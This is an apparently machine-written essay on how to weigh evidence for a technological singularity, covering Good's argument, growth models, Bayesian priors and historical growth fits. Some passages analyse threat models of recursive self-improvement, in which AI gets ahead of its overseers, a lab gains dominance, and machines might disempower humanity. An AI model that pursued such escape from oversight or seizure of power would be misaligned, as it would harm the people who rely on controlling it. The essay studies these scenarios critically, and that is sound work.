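# Evidential standards for speculative claims about a technological singularity

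## What singularity claims say and what can count as support

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it causes a break in human history, called a technological singularity. Mathematicians, philosophers, computer scientists and novelists have argued about the idea since the 1950s. They disagree about how likely a singularity is, and because nobody has observed one, much of the argument is about what evidence could justify an opinion either way.

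The term "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which technology seemed to be speeding up toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, later popularized the term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he thought that von Neumann still had ordinary technical progress in mind. The idea that smarter-than-human machines would cause the singularity came from someone else.

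### Good's argument

I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, remarked that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that everyone now cites. It has four steps:

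1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual task.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called the outcome an intelligence explosion, meaning sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence. The mechanism that is supposed to cause it is now called recursive self-improvement, in which each improved AI system helps produce the next improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process it drives, and the singularity as the end state.

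Step 1 is a definition, and step 2 is hard to deny. Step 3 is strong. If the first ultraintelligent machine is about the best that humans can build, then a designer better than any human should be able to build a better one, provided that a better one is possible. Step 4 is much weaker, because Good didn't specify how large the improvements would be or how long each step would take. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before. The scores after the first machine are 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, and they never pass 120, so there is no explosion even though every machine designs a better one.

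So the argument needs another premise, about returns to research: how much progress a given increase in research effort yields. (The philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt the argument with explicit premises about this.)

Vinge adopted Good's reasoning and expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, whether from computers, networks, brain–computer interfaces or biology. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The best-known version of the idea is in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, describes a coming period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life, and people merge with their machines.

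### A quantity, its growth, and a break

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, and a horizon past which nobody can predict anything. A person could accept one of these claims and reject another.

In the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues looked for what accounts of the singularity share, aiming to turn the idea into a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture". They settled on two features that are jointly necessary and sufficient for a text to count as proposing a singularity: acceleration in some quantity and a discontinuity in human history. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad splits the first feature in two. On his reading, a singularity hypothesis names a quantity, claims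 that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and claims that this growth will lead to a discontinuity.

Each part of a singularity claim needs its own support, and claims differ in the quantity they use. Good used intelligence, Kurzweil favours the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, and economists prefer output. The American historian Henry Adams, writing in the 1900s, used the amount of coal that society consumed. Eden and colleagues recount that he derived a formula from it that put the singularity at about 2025. Coal was a sensible measure of technology in 1904, but nobody uses it now. The choice matters because an easily measured quantity is seldom the one that would cause a break in history. The falling price of computation is well documented, but it supports a claim about intelligence only if someone shows how cheaper computation leads to greater intelligence.

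Someone can also accept the other parts of a singularity claim while denying the discontinuity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, added superintelligence to the list of defining features, and discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson as someone who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity. For Chaisson, superintelligence would matter no more, on a cosmic scale, than earlier leaps in complexity. Better data on AI would do little to change this view, because the disagreement is about what counts as a discontinuity. Eden also distinguishes superintelligent software from superintelligent enhanced humans, two scenarios that newspapers mix up. Good's argument and most of the dispute over evidence concern machines.

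### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Only the middle part, accelerating growth, can be stated exactly in mathematics. If x is the quantity, dx/dt is the speed at which it grows. In linear growth, dx/dt is constant, so x increases by the same amount each year. In exponential growth, the speed is proportional to the quantity, dx/dt = kx, so x increases by the same percentage each year. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as x gets larger, and x goes to infinity at a finite date. The simplest example is dx/dt = kx².

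The table follows three quantities that all start at 1 and all start out growing at a rate of 10 percent a year.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no finite value |

To see where the hyperbolic column gets its last entry, divide both sides of dx/dt = kx² by x² and integrate from time 0, when x has its starting value x₀. This gives

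1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, and therefore x = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀), and x passes every finite level before then. In the table, k is 0.1 and x₀ is 1, so the date is year 10. Solving dx/dt = kx the same way gives x = x₀eᵏᵗ, which is enormous for large t but finite at every t.

An exponential quantity always takes the same time to double, so no finite period is long enough for infinitely many doublings. The hyperbolic quantity in the table takes 5 years to double the first time, 2.5 years the second and 1.25 years the third. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 10 years.

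After two years, the three columns differ by about 4 percent. Any realistic measurement of AI capability has a larger error than that, so early data can fit all three curves even though they give very different values for year 10. Anyone who extrapolates from that data needs another reason to prefer one curve, and the forecast then depends mostly on that reason.

A rising percentage rate does not guarantee a finite date, either. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers the general case in which the speed of growth is any positive function f(x). The time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(x) from the starting value x₀ upward, so the date is finite only if that integral is. If f(x) is a power of x, any power above 1 gives a finite date. But if f(x) is x log x, the percentage rate rises without limit and the integral is still infinite. Starting from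 2, such a quantity reaches about 6.6, 168 and 1.1 million after one, two and three units of time, and it stays finite at every later date. "Faster than exponential" and "infinite by a certain date" are therefore separate claims, though the formulas that modellers most often use obscure the difference.

The word "accelerating" is also ambiguous. If intelligence goes from 1 to 2 to 4, its absolute growth speeds up while its percentage growth stays the same. Thorstad points out that exponential growth therefore counts as accelerating only in the absolute sense, and that it may be too slow for an explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, but about twenty years with a doubling every two years. Thorstad adds that the hypothesis requires fast growth to continue through many orders of magnitude, and that many quantities grow explosively for a while and then level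 off. For example, a 1960 hyperbolic fit to world population implied an infinite population by 2026.

Sandberg found few if any writers who think a literal infinity is plausible, and Forethought treats the infinite point as a sign that the model must stop fitting reality sometime earlier. That is a reasonable way to use such a model, but the size of the explosion then depends on where the real process departs from the curve, and the equation can't be used to determine that.

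Kurzweil expects growth to become so steep that it looks vertical, though its rate stays finite. He writes of the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon turns explosive. A pure exponential has no knee, because its shape is the same everywhere and the apparent bend moves when someone rescales the axis. A date such as Kurzweil's 2045 therefore has to come from a claim about a threshold, such as the amount of computation at which machines overtake people, and that claim needs its own evidence.

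### Kinds of support

Writers have offered five main kinds of support for these claims. At its best, each could show something different:

- A conceptual argument, such as Good's, could show that a singularity follows from stated premises, so that whoever rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.
- A historical trend could show how a quantity has grown so far, and what to expect if the causes of that growth persist.
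- A formal model could show which assumptions lead to an explosion and which lead to a plateau.
- A direct measurement could show how much AI is speeding up AI research now.
- Expert testimony could show what informed people believe, which counts as evidence as far as their expertise reaches the question.

The standard trend-based case, which Eden and colleagues call the Argument from Acceleration, has three premises: technological progress has long been accelerating; there are good reasons to think it will continue to do so for several more decades; and if it does, it will radically transform bodies, minds and societies. The conclusion is that a radical transformation is likely. Critics mostly attack the second premise. I think most readers would agree that they are right to, because the historical data bear directly only on the first.

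Sandberg values models less for their predictions than for making modelers state their assumptions, so that others can change one and see what happens. The example above with a 120-point ceiling is a small model of this sort. It gives no reason to expect a plateau, but it shows that Good's four steps are compatible with one.

Direct measurement is the newest kind of support. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment that the AI company Anthropic had commissioned. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would earlier have risen in two, and METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio objects that benchmarks favour tasks whose answers a computer can check, and notes that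 Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Even if the figure is accurate, it describes only one cycle of improvement, while Good's step 4 concerns many.

AI researchers know far more than outsiders about how present systems work. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that this knowledge is less decisive than policymakers assume, because forecasts of a transformation also depend on beliefs about how technology has changed over the long run. Engineers have no special training in that history. This weakens the testimony of confident sceptics in the laboratories as much as that of confident believers.

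### Possible, probable, worth acting on

Good's paper contains three kinds of claims. The first is about what is possible, namely that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. The second is about probability, as when Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, though no one did. The third is about what to do, as when Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early. People often present support for one kind of claim as support for another.

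Vinge moved from possibility to prediction in a single sentence: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that automation brings such economic and military advantages that a law against it would only let someone else get there first. This is a serious argument that a decision to stop would not prevent a singularity. It does not rule out other defeaters (conditions that would prevent the predicted outcome), such as a catastrophe that ends the research or improvements becoming too hard to find. Fisher and Severini contrast Vinge with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who makes the outcome depend on two conditions: superintelligence has to be technically feasible, and current trends in technology have to continue. Someone who gives the first condition a 90 percent probability, and the second 40 percent if the first holds, should give both together 36 percent, and so can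 be nearly sure that superintelligence is possible while thinking that it probably won't happen.

Whether to act also depends on how much is at stake, what a precaution costs and how much difference it makes. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units and has a 1 percent chance of happening, and a precaution that costs 2 units would halve that chance. The precaution reduces the expected loss by 5 units, so it is worth taking even though the disaster almost certainly will not happen. If the chance were 60 percent but no available precaution could change it, none would be worth its cost.

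Believing in an intelligence explosion does not settle whether to speed up or slow down AI development. Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon. Sixty years later, Forethought takes the same feedback loop seriously and lists speed limits, enforced pauses and bans among the possible responses.

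## How much evidence an extraordinary claim needs

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level of it. He rejects the explosive growth that advocates expect to follow, though he does not argue that it is impossible. The first of his five reasons is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The other four concern obstacles to growth, such as good ideas becoming harder to find.

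### Thorstad's standard

Thorstad considers the claim extraordinary because of the amount of growth it needs. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two advocates of the hypothesis, set their minimum target at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Chalmers considers a machine that exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. In a model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

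Thorstad says people who predict such growth need to give "many excellent reasons" to think it will happen. It isn't enough to show that the growth is physically possible or that the evidence fails to rule it out, or to offer a few suggestive considerations. He thinks low confidence in the hypothesis is appropriate until they give stronger support.

This puts the burden of proof on believers. The burden of proof is the obligation to supply support, and it falls on whoever loses the argument if nobody supplies any. The philosophers Pigliucci and Boudry complain that in disputes about pseudoscience, both sides often just throw the burden at each other as a rhetorical move. They think the idea can still do serious work if people state it in terms of Bayesian probability. Thorstad goes some way toward this in a footnote, where he defines an extraordinary claim as an implausible one, meaning one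 with a low prior probability. (A prior probability is how likely someone judges a claim to be before considering the evidence in question.)

He also thinks that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which goes further than saying that nobody has supported it well. A claim with no good evidence either way keeps its prior probability, so an unsupported claim is almost certainly false only if its prior was very low.

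### The history of the maxim

The astronomer Carl Sagan made the maxim famous in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*, while discussing claims such as levitation and alien visits. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces it to eighteenth-century arguments about miracles. David Hume wrote in 1748 that if someone claimed to have seen a dead man come back to life, he would believe it only if it would be a greater miracle for the witness to be lying or mistaken. Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1812 that more extraordinary events need stronger proofs. In a 1987 passage quoted in an online essay, also called *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?*, the sociologist Marcello Truzzi put the burden of proof on the claimant and made it heavier the more extraordinary the claim.

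Deming thinks that people misuse the maxim, mainly because Sagan never defined "extraordinary". Truzzi defined it as "unexpected", but what is unexpected depends on the person. Deming prefers what he takes to be Hume's definition: a claim is extraordinary only if a massive amount of existing evidence directly contradicts it. A claim doesn't qualify just because it is new or because most people disbelieve it. One of his examples is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America about 12,900 years ago and cooled the climate. Sediments of that age contain extra iridium, glass spherules and signs of widespread fires, yet critics called the idea extraordinary and worried about science's credibility.

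The singularity hypothesis is probably not extraordinary on Deming's definition. Plenty of evidence shows that other kinds of growth level off, but there is no long record of self-improving machines that failed to take off. I think Thorstad's definition is more useful here because it applies to unprecedented events. Nobody has observed a colony on Mars either, but most people would want good evidence before believing that the first one will choose a seven-year-old as its governor. The drawback is that people start from different priors, which is Truzzi's problem again.

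Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent believer in an intelligence explosion, objects instead to "modest epistemology", the view that people should be very hesitant to trust their own reasoning when it is novel or when others disagree. He criticizes software developer Hal Finney's version of the maxim, under which anyone who departs from the majority view needs strong justification. As a counterexample, Yudkowsky described how reading economics blogs had made him confident that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy before 2013 was costing Japan trillions of dollars.

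Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, replies that this was itself an extraordinary claim based on thin evidence. Yudkowsky pointed to economic growth of 2.3 percent after the bank loosened its policy. But another critic, Matthew Barnett, saw no significant change in the trend, and even Scott Sumner, the blogger Yudkowsky had relied on, thought "trillions" seemed excessive.

Yudkowsky's general point can still be right even if an example is bad, though. Going against the majority is different from having a low prior probability. The majority's opinion is a good reason for a low prior only if the majority knows a lot about the question. Thorstad distinguishes the two in his footnote, but he is less careful in his blog post, where he introduces his examples as claims that "most observers" regard as extraordinary.

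### The maxim as arithmetic

Bayes' theorem turns Thorstad's definition into a calculation. It uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 10 is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

The posterior odds are a claim's odds after accounting for the evidence. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a result would turn up 60 percent of the time if a singularity were coming and 3 percent of the time if not, its Bayes factor is 20, which is fairly strong evidence.

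Two people can agree that this result multiplies the odds by 20 and still disagree about whether a singularity is likely, because they started with different priors. For someone with a prior of 1 in 1,000, the result raises the odds from 1:999 to 20:999, which is a probability of 20/1,019, or about 2 percent. For someone with a prior of 1 in 10, it raises the odds from 1:9 to 20:9, which is a probability of 20/29, or about 69 percent.

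The table gives the probability after the evidence for these and some other cases.

| Prior probability | Bayes factor 5 | Bayes factor 20 | Bayes factor 100 | Bayes factor 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 69% | 92% | 99% |

The formula multiplies the prior odds by a factor for the evidence, so a hundredfold disagreement about either one changes the result equally. But nearly all the evidence about an unprecedented future event is indirect, and a factor in the hundreds would be hard to defend for any of it. Priors can easily differ by that much, so the dispute is mostly about the prior.

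An example comes from the comments under *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader there considers hyperbolic growth one of the more robust long-term patterns in world history, and so finds nothing extraordinary in the idea that it will approximately continue. That reader and Thorstad could agree about every new measurement and still end up far apart. (Which past cases should set the prior is a large question of its own.)

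The arithmetic supports Thorstad's point about mere possibility. A singularity can't happen unless it is physically possible, so someone who learns for certain that it is possible should divide their probability for a singularity by their earlier probability that it was possible. If they were already 90 percent sure it was possible, a prior of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 900. Evidence that simply fails to rule out the hypothesis can have even less effect. If that evidence is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false, its Bayes factor is 1 and the probability of a singularity stays the same.

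Thorstad's demand for excellent reasons is too strict, however, because many weak reasons can together provide strong evidence. Ten independent considerations that each double the odds multiply them by 1,024, which is enough to raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about even odds. Three would raise it only to 0.8 percent. Independence is hard to achieve, though. If all ten assume that AI research will keep yielding good returns, they are closer to one consideration than to ten.

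A low prior doesn't always call for unusual evidence. Suppose a lottery machine holds a million numbered balls, and a reporter who is right 99 percent of the time says that number 417,302 came up. The prior probability was one in a million, but readers should believe the report, because a mistaken reporter would almost certainly have named some other number. In an example from Laplace, an urn holds 999,999 white balls and one black one. If the same reporter says that someone drew the black ball, the probability that the report is true is only about 1 in 10,000, because every mistake about a white ball produces the same report.

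The strength of evidence for an extraordinary claim depends heavily on how often that evidence would turn up if the claim were false. A vivid, detailed story about an intelligence explosion is weak evidence, since a good writer could produce one whether or not an explosion was coming.

Thorstad's list of reasons also risks double counting. He counts the maxim as one reason for doubt and the obstacles to growth as four more. But the maxim has force only if the prior is low, and the obvious reason for a low prior is that fast growth usually runs into obstacles. Someone who sets the prior at 1 in 1,000 for that reason can't use the same obstacles again to lower it to 1 in 10,000. Thorstad separately argues that the prior is low because the growth rates are unusual, but that is close to the same reason.

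### Strong and weak versions

A more modest claim can have a much higher prior, in which case it needs less evidence. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, use this point in *Rebooting the singularity*, their reply to critics such as Thorstad. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which predicts sustained growth to many times human intelligence, from a weak version, which predicts a shorter period of rapid progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, and that it has considerably stronger arguments for it and much less compelling objections against it. They also defend the strong version, using data on machine learning and a mathematical model.

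The weak version of the claim, that there will be a short period of rapid growth, is easier to support than the strong version, that there will be a long one. A long period has to begin with a short one, so the weak version is true whenever the strong version is, and it can't be less probable. It may be far more probable. Someone who gives the weak version a probability of 30 percent, and thinks that one such burst in twenty would turn into a full explosion, should give the strong version 1.5 percent.

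Thorstad's objections also apply less strongly to the weak version. He allows that declining research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". The decline becomes a large problem when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

It's less clear that the weak version is nearly as worrying. The best argument that it is nearly as worrying is that the danger comes from AI getting ahead of the people who oversee it, and depends much less on how far ahead it finally gets. Suppose AI research runs at ten times its normal speed for a year and then slows down. Regulators and safety researchers would have one year to prepare for ten years of progress. That would be a serious problem even if no machine were as far above humans as humans are above mice.

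But suppose research runs at double speed for six months. Regulators would get a year's worth of progress in half the time, which is awkward but not obviously dangerous. A short period of rapid progress could describe either case, so defenders of the weak version need to specify its speed and length before anyone can tell how worrying it is.

### The charge of retreat

Thorstad objects to talk of a weak version of the hypothesis. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety interview recorded in October 2025, he complained that people had lately added the word "weak" to "backpedal" out of earlier claims. He said that the 2012 collection by Eden and colleagues had settled the definition, and that the weak version is "an entirely different claim" that needs its own discussion. He named nobody, and the view he described, on which AI will grow but not necessarily at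 an accelerating rate, sounds weaker than the one that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend.

He is mostly right about the history. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defined a singularity as a rapid increase to intelligence far above human levels, and Eden's definition also requires superintelligence. But the word "weak" is older than the complaint suggests. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) already distinguished a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. The stated purpose was to avoid ambiguity. However, this weak singularity involves no particular speed, so it differs from Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's, and readers have to check which meaning a writer intends.

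People are supposed to drop claims they can't support, so refining a claim is a problem only if its defenders still draw conclusions that depend on the original version.

Thorstad's paper offers a way to check this. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's well-known argument for existential risk from AI uses the singularity hypothesis to reach a single superintelligent system that quickly dominates the world. Thorstad commends later writers who argue for existential risk without the hypothesis, but says that they have more to prove:

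- Slower growth gives rivals time to compete, so they have to explain how one system would come to dominate.
- Less powerful machines might be unable to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of one.
- If the threat is more distant, they have to explain why people should work on it now, with techniques that may be obsolete by the time it arrives.

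The weak version does reasonably well on urgency. The burst it predicts begins once AI can contribute to AI research, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI already does.

Whether one laboratory would come to dominate depends on how far ahead it is and how much its research speeds up. Suppose the leading laboratory is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its research speeds up tenfold. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made progress that would have taken five years at the old speed. That is a huge lead, unless the speedup ends early or the rival copies the results.

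The weak version gives the least support to claims about machines taking power. Machines that are somewhat better than people at AI research may or may not be able to disempower humanity, and a short burst of progress doesn't show that they could. So someone who gives up the strong version can still worry almost as much about being unprepared, but should be less confident that humanity will permanently lose control, unless they have a separate argument that it will.

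Kirk-Giannini's talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* nearly meets this test. In the abstract, Kirk-Giannini concedes that the most extreme scenarios are "highly improbable" and defends only the claim that self-improvement may cause safety-relevant changes in a short time. "Nearly as worrying" is a stronger conclusion, and it needs the separate argument about power to cover existential risk.

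### Whether a few days would be enough

Another commenter under *Summary* objected to the requirement that growth be sustained, asking whether a "prolonged" period meant five years or a hundred and why a singularity would need more than a few days of explosion. Someone replied that growth must be sustained because a singularity is meant to be a discontinuity, and fast growth that soon stops, as world population growth did, is impressive but hardly a break in history. The commenter answered that the break comes when humans are no longer the smartest agents in the world and no longer control their own fate.

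In Thorstad's requirement, "sustained" refers to orders of magnitude, and part of the trouble is that it sounds like a length of time. His paper treats Bostrom's takeoff within "minutes, hours or days" as one form of the hypothesis, so a few days could be enough.

A prediction that intelligence will increase a thousandfold in three days needs more evidence than a prediction of the same increase over ten years. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. To fit them into three days at an exponential rate, intelligence would have to double about every seven hours. On a simple hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity after three days, the first doubling takes a day and a half, and the tenth takes about four minutes. Forethought points out that growth toward infinity at a finite date requires the generation time, the time for one trip around the feedback loop, to rapidly approach zero. A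 system that needs even an hour to train its successor could not follow this curve to the end.

The commenter may have meant only that machines would slightly surpass humans within a few days. That is much easier to believe, but then the discontinuity needs its own argument. The cleverest people don't run the world now, so being slightly cleverer than everyone else is evidently not enough to take control of it.

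The reader who defended hyperbolic growth suggests that AI could supply orders of magnitude more "effective intellectual labour" than humans do, even if no machine is orders of magnitude smarter than a human. This replaces one vastly superior mind with a very large number of good ones. It may well be the better argument, but its defenders would have to show that these many minds could do what Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected of the single one.

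## Choosing the comparison class: past growth or new causes

People often set a prior probability by looking at how often similar things have happened. The cases they pick form a reference class, and a singularity can look absurd or fairly ordinary depending on the class. Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, compares three. taw, a user of the forum LessWrong, put the singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and said such beliefs had come true 0 percent of the time. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, put it among the rare occasions when growth suddenly sped up, such as the start of farming and the start of industry. Yudkowsky's own choice, if he had to make one, would be the origin of life and the arrival of human designers. Anyone who had expected the future to resemble the past before either of those events would have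 been badly wrong.

This is the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies don't determine which class to use. All three could be right about their own cases, because taw counts predictions while Hanson and Yudkowsky count events. Nearly every prophet of a new world may have been wrong even though the world has changed completely a few times. So taw's class is mainly a reason to distrust believers, and it matters most if they reached their belief the way the prophets did. Even a record of unbroken failure doesn't justify a probability of zero. Laplace's rule adds one success and one failure to the record, so after 50 failed prophecies out of 50, the next would have a 1 in 52 chance of coming true.

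In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) frames the choice using a distinction he quotes from Kahneman and Lovallo. Taking an inside view means basing a prediction on the details of the case at hand, such as the plan and the obstacles to it, while taking an outside view means basing it on the statistics of similar past cases. Hanson thinks people rely too heavily on inside views and forget how fast errors accumulate. A story with ten steps, each 90 percent likely given the ones before, has only a 35 percent chance of being entirely right.

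Good evidence supports the outside view in everyday planning. Yudkowsky describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline and finished 1 day before it. Researchers also asked when they had finished similar work in the past, and the students answered "1 day before deadline", which would have been the right forecast for these essays too.

### Hanson's growth modes

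Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried to quantify the outside view, starting from a history of world output by the economist Brad De Long. Direct estimates of world output go back only a century or two, so De Long worked from population estimates, since income per person stayed near subsistence for most of history. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted two newer population estimates, one of about ten thousand people around 2 million BC and one of about half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BC. He entered the second at 750,000 BC.

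Only two of the 54 points in the series cover the nearly two million years before 10,000 BC, and they can't show that growth was steady between them. Hanson relies on a genetic study that could not reject exponential growth over the period, which is much weaker than evidence that growth was exponential.

He fitted one model that adds four exponentials together and another that combines three, with an extra parameter for how gradually each mode of growth gives way to the next. The table shows the doubling times, with the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

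| Mode | Four exponentials | Three exponentials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | about 3 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

Both models fit with an average error of less than 2 percent. The unnamed mode has no obvious historical meaning, and Hanson thinks it is there only to smooth the slow change from farming to industry. For the last row, he assumed the next speed-up would be as large as one of the earlier ones.

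Hanson prefers the three-mode model and calls its estimate "remarkably precise". But the precision comes from the choice of model, since adding the exponentials instead allows a doubling time of four years with the same 54 data points. Hanson had given a range of one month to four years in a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*. In another version of the abstract, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles in days.

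In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a popular version of the argument in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson says that earlier transitions sped growth up by a factor of 60 to 250, and that an economy now doubling every 15 years would therefore soon double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Hanson's shorter range makes sense only if the starting point is the three-mode model's doubling time of 6.3 years, a growth rate the world economy hasn't reached.

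Hanson also tested the models by refitting them to data from before 1900. The four-exponential model then predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The model Hanson prefers predicted only 22-fold. The four-exponential model's result is impressive, but the speed-up it predicted was already under way in 1900, and predicting one that hasn't begun is harder.

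In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson admits that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor", and proposes a test that doesn't need output figures. If his model is right, growth should have accelerated smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites finds of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected, and of a 20,000-year-old settlement with artifacts typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they give little evidence of how fast the economy would grow in the next mode.

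### Roodman's hyperbola

The same history can also look like one continuous acceleration. *A note on historical economic growth* presents both readings and explains why the difference matters. If industry was a new mode of growth, people have to ask whether another is possible, whereas continuous acceleration already implies faster growth.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, took the continuous reading. He used world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and left out earlier dates because the numbers become "especially conjectural". The later numbers are also rough, since until about 1800 they are mostly population estimates converted into dollars. The figure for 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion, is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year.

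Roodman's model lets growth speed up as output rises, and it includes random shocks such as plagues and wars. He fitted it to the data and then simulated thousands of possible histories. Starting from 2019, the median simulation reached infinite output in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite was about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

That last number accounts for random events and errors in the fitted parameters, but not for the possibility that Roodman's model has the wrong form, so it shouldn't be read as a probability about the real world. Someone who gives that possibility 10 percent should be far less certain of an explosion than the model's result implies, however small the model's probability of no explosion.

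Roodman found signs that a hyperbola is the wrong form for the model. For each date, he fitted the model to earlier data only and checked where actual output fell in the range it predicted. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile each time. If the model were right, the chance of any given three consecutive results all being that high would be one in a thousand. All four results since 1990 were low. A hyperbola smooths over both the faster growth of the industrial revolution and the slower growth of recent decades.

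The date also depends heavily on the data and the fitting method. Hanson had fitted a simple hyperbola to his longer series, with an average error of 10 percent, and the curve went to infinity in 2004.

### Kurzweil's cascade

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is more ambitious than either model. Fisher and Severini explain that it starts from the exponential improvement of computer chips. Any single technology follows an S-curve: it improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Kurzweil argues that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, so the successive S-curves add up to exponential growth. He extends the pattern back to the Big Bang, to include the first chemical structures, life, brains and human technology, and forward to a singularity in the mid-2040s.

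The data on chips are good, but the older part of the record is a list of events that somebody chose, and nobody measured a single quantity throughout. People also know the recent past in more detail, so a historian listing twenty important events in a town's history might put ten of them in the last century even if nothing sped up. A list of milestones that gets denser toward the present is therefore weak evidence of acceleration.

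Thorstad cites the forecaster Theodore Modis for the opposite warning, that people who extrapolate accelerating growth tend to neglect how likely it is to flatten out. The usual equation for an S-curve is dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L), where L is the ceiling. While x is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. If x starts at 1 and the ceiling is 1,000, the S-curve is at 9.9 when a pure exponential reaches 10, at 91 when the exponential reaches 100, and at 909 when it reaches 10,000. Someone who has seen only the early growth therefore has almost no chance of finding the ceiling in the data.

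This is a good objection to extrapolating forever, but it doesn't establish where growth would stop, and a singularity doesn't require endless growth. If machine intelligence levelled off at a thousand times the human level, Modis would be right that growth has a limit, but the intelligence explosion Good described would still have happened. Kurzweil's cascade has a similar gap, because it doesn't explain why the next technology should arrive in time as earlier ones did.

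### The population forecast for 2026

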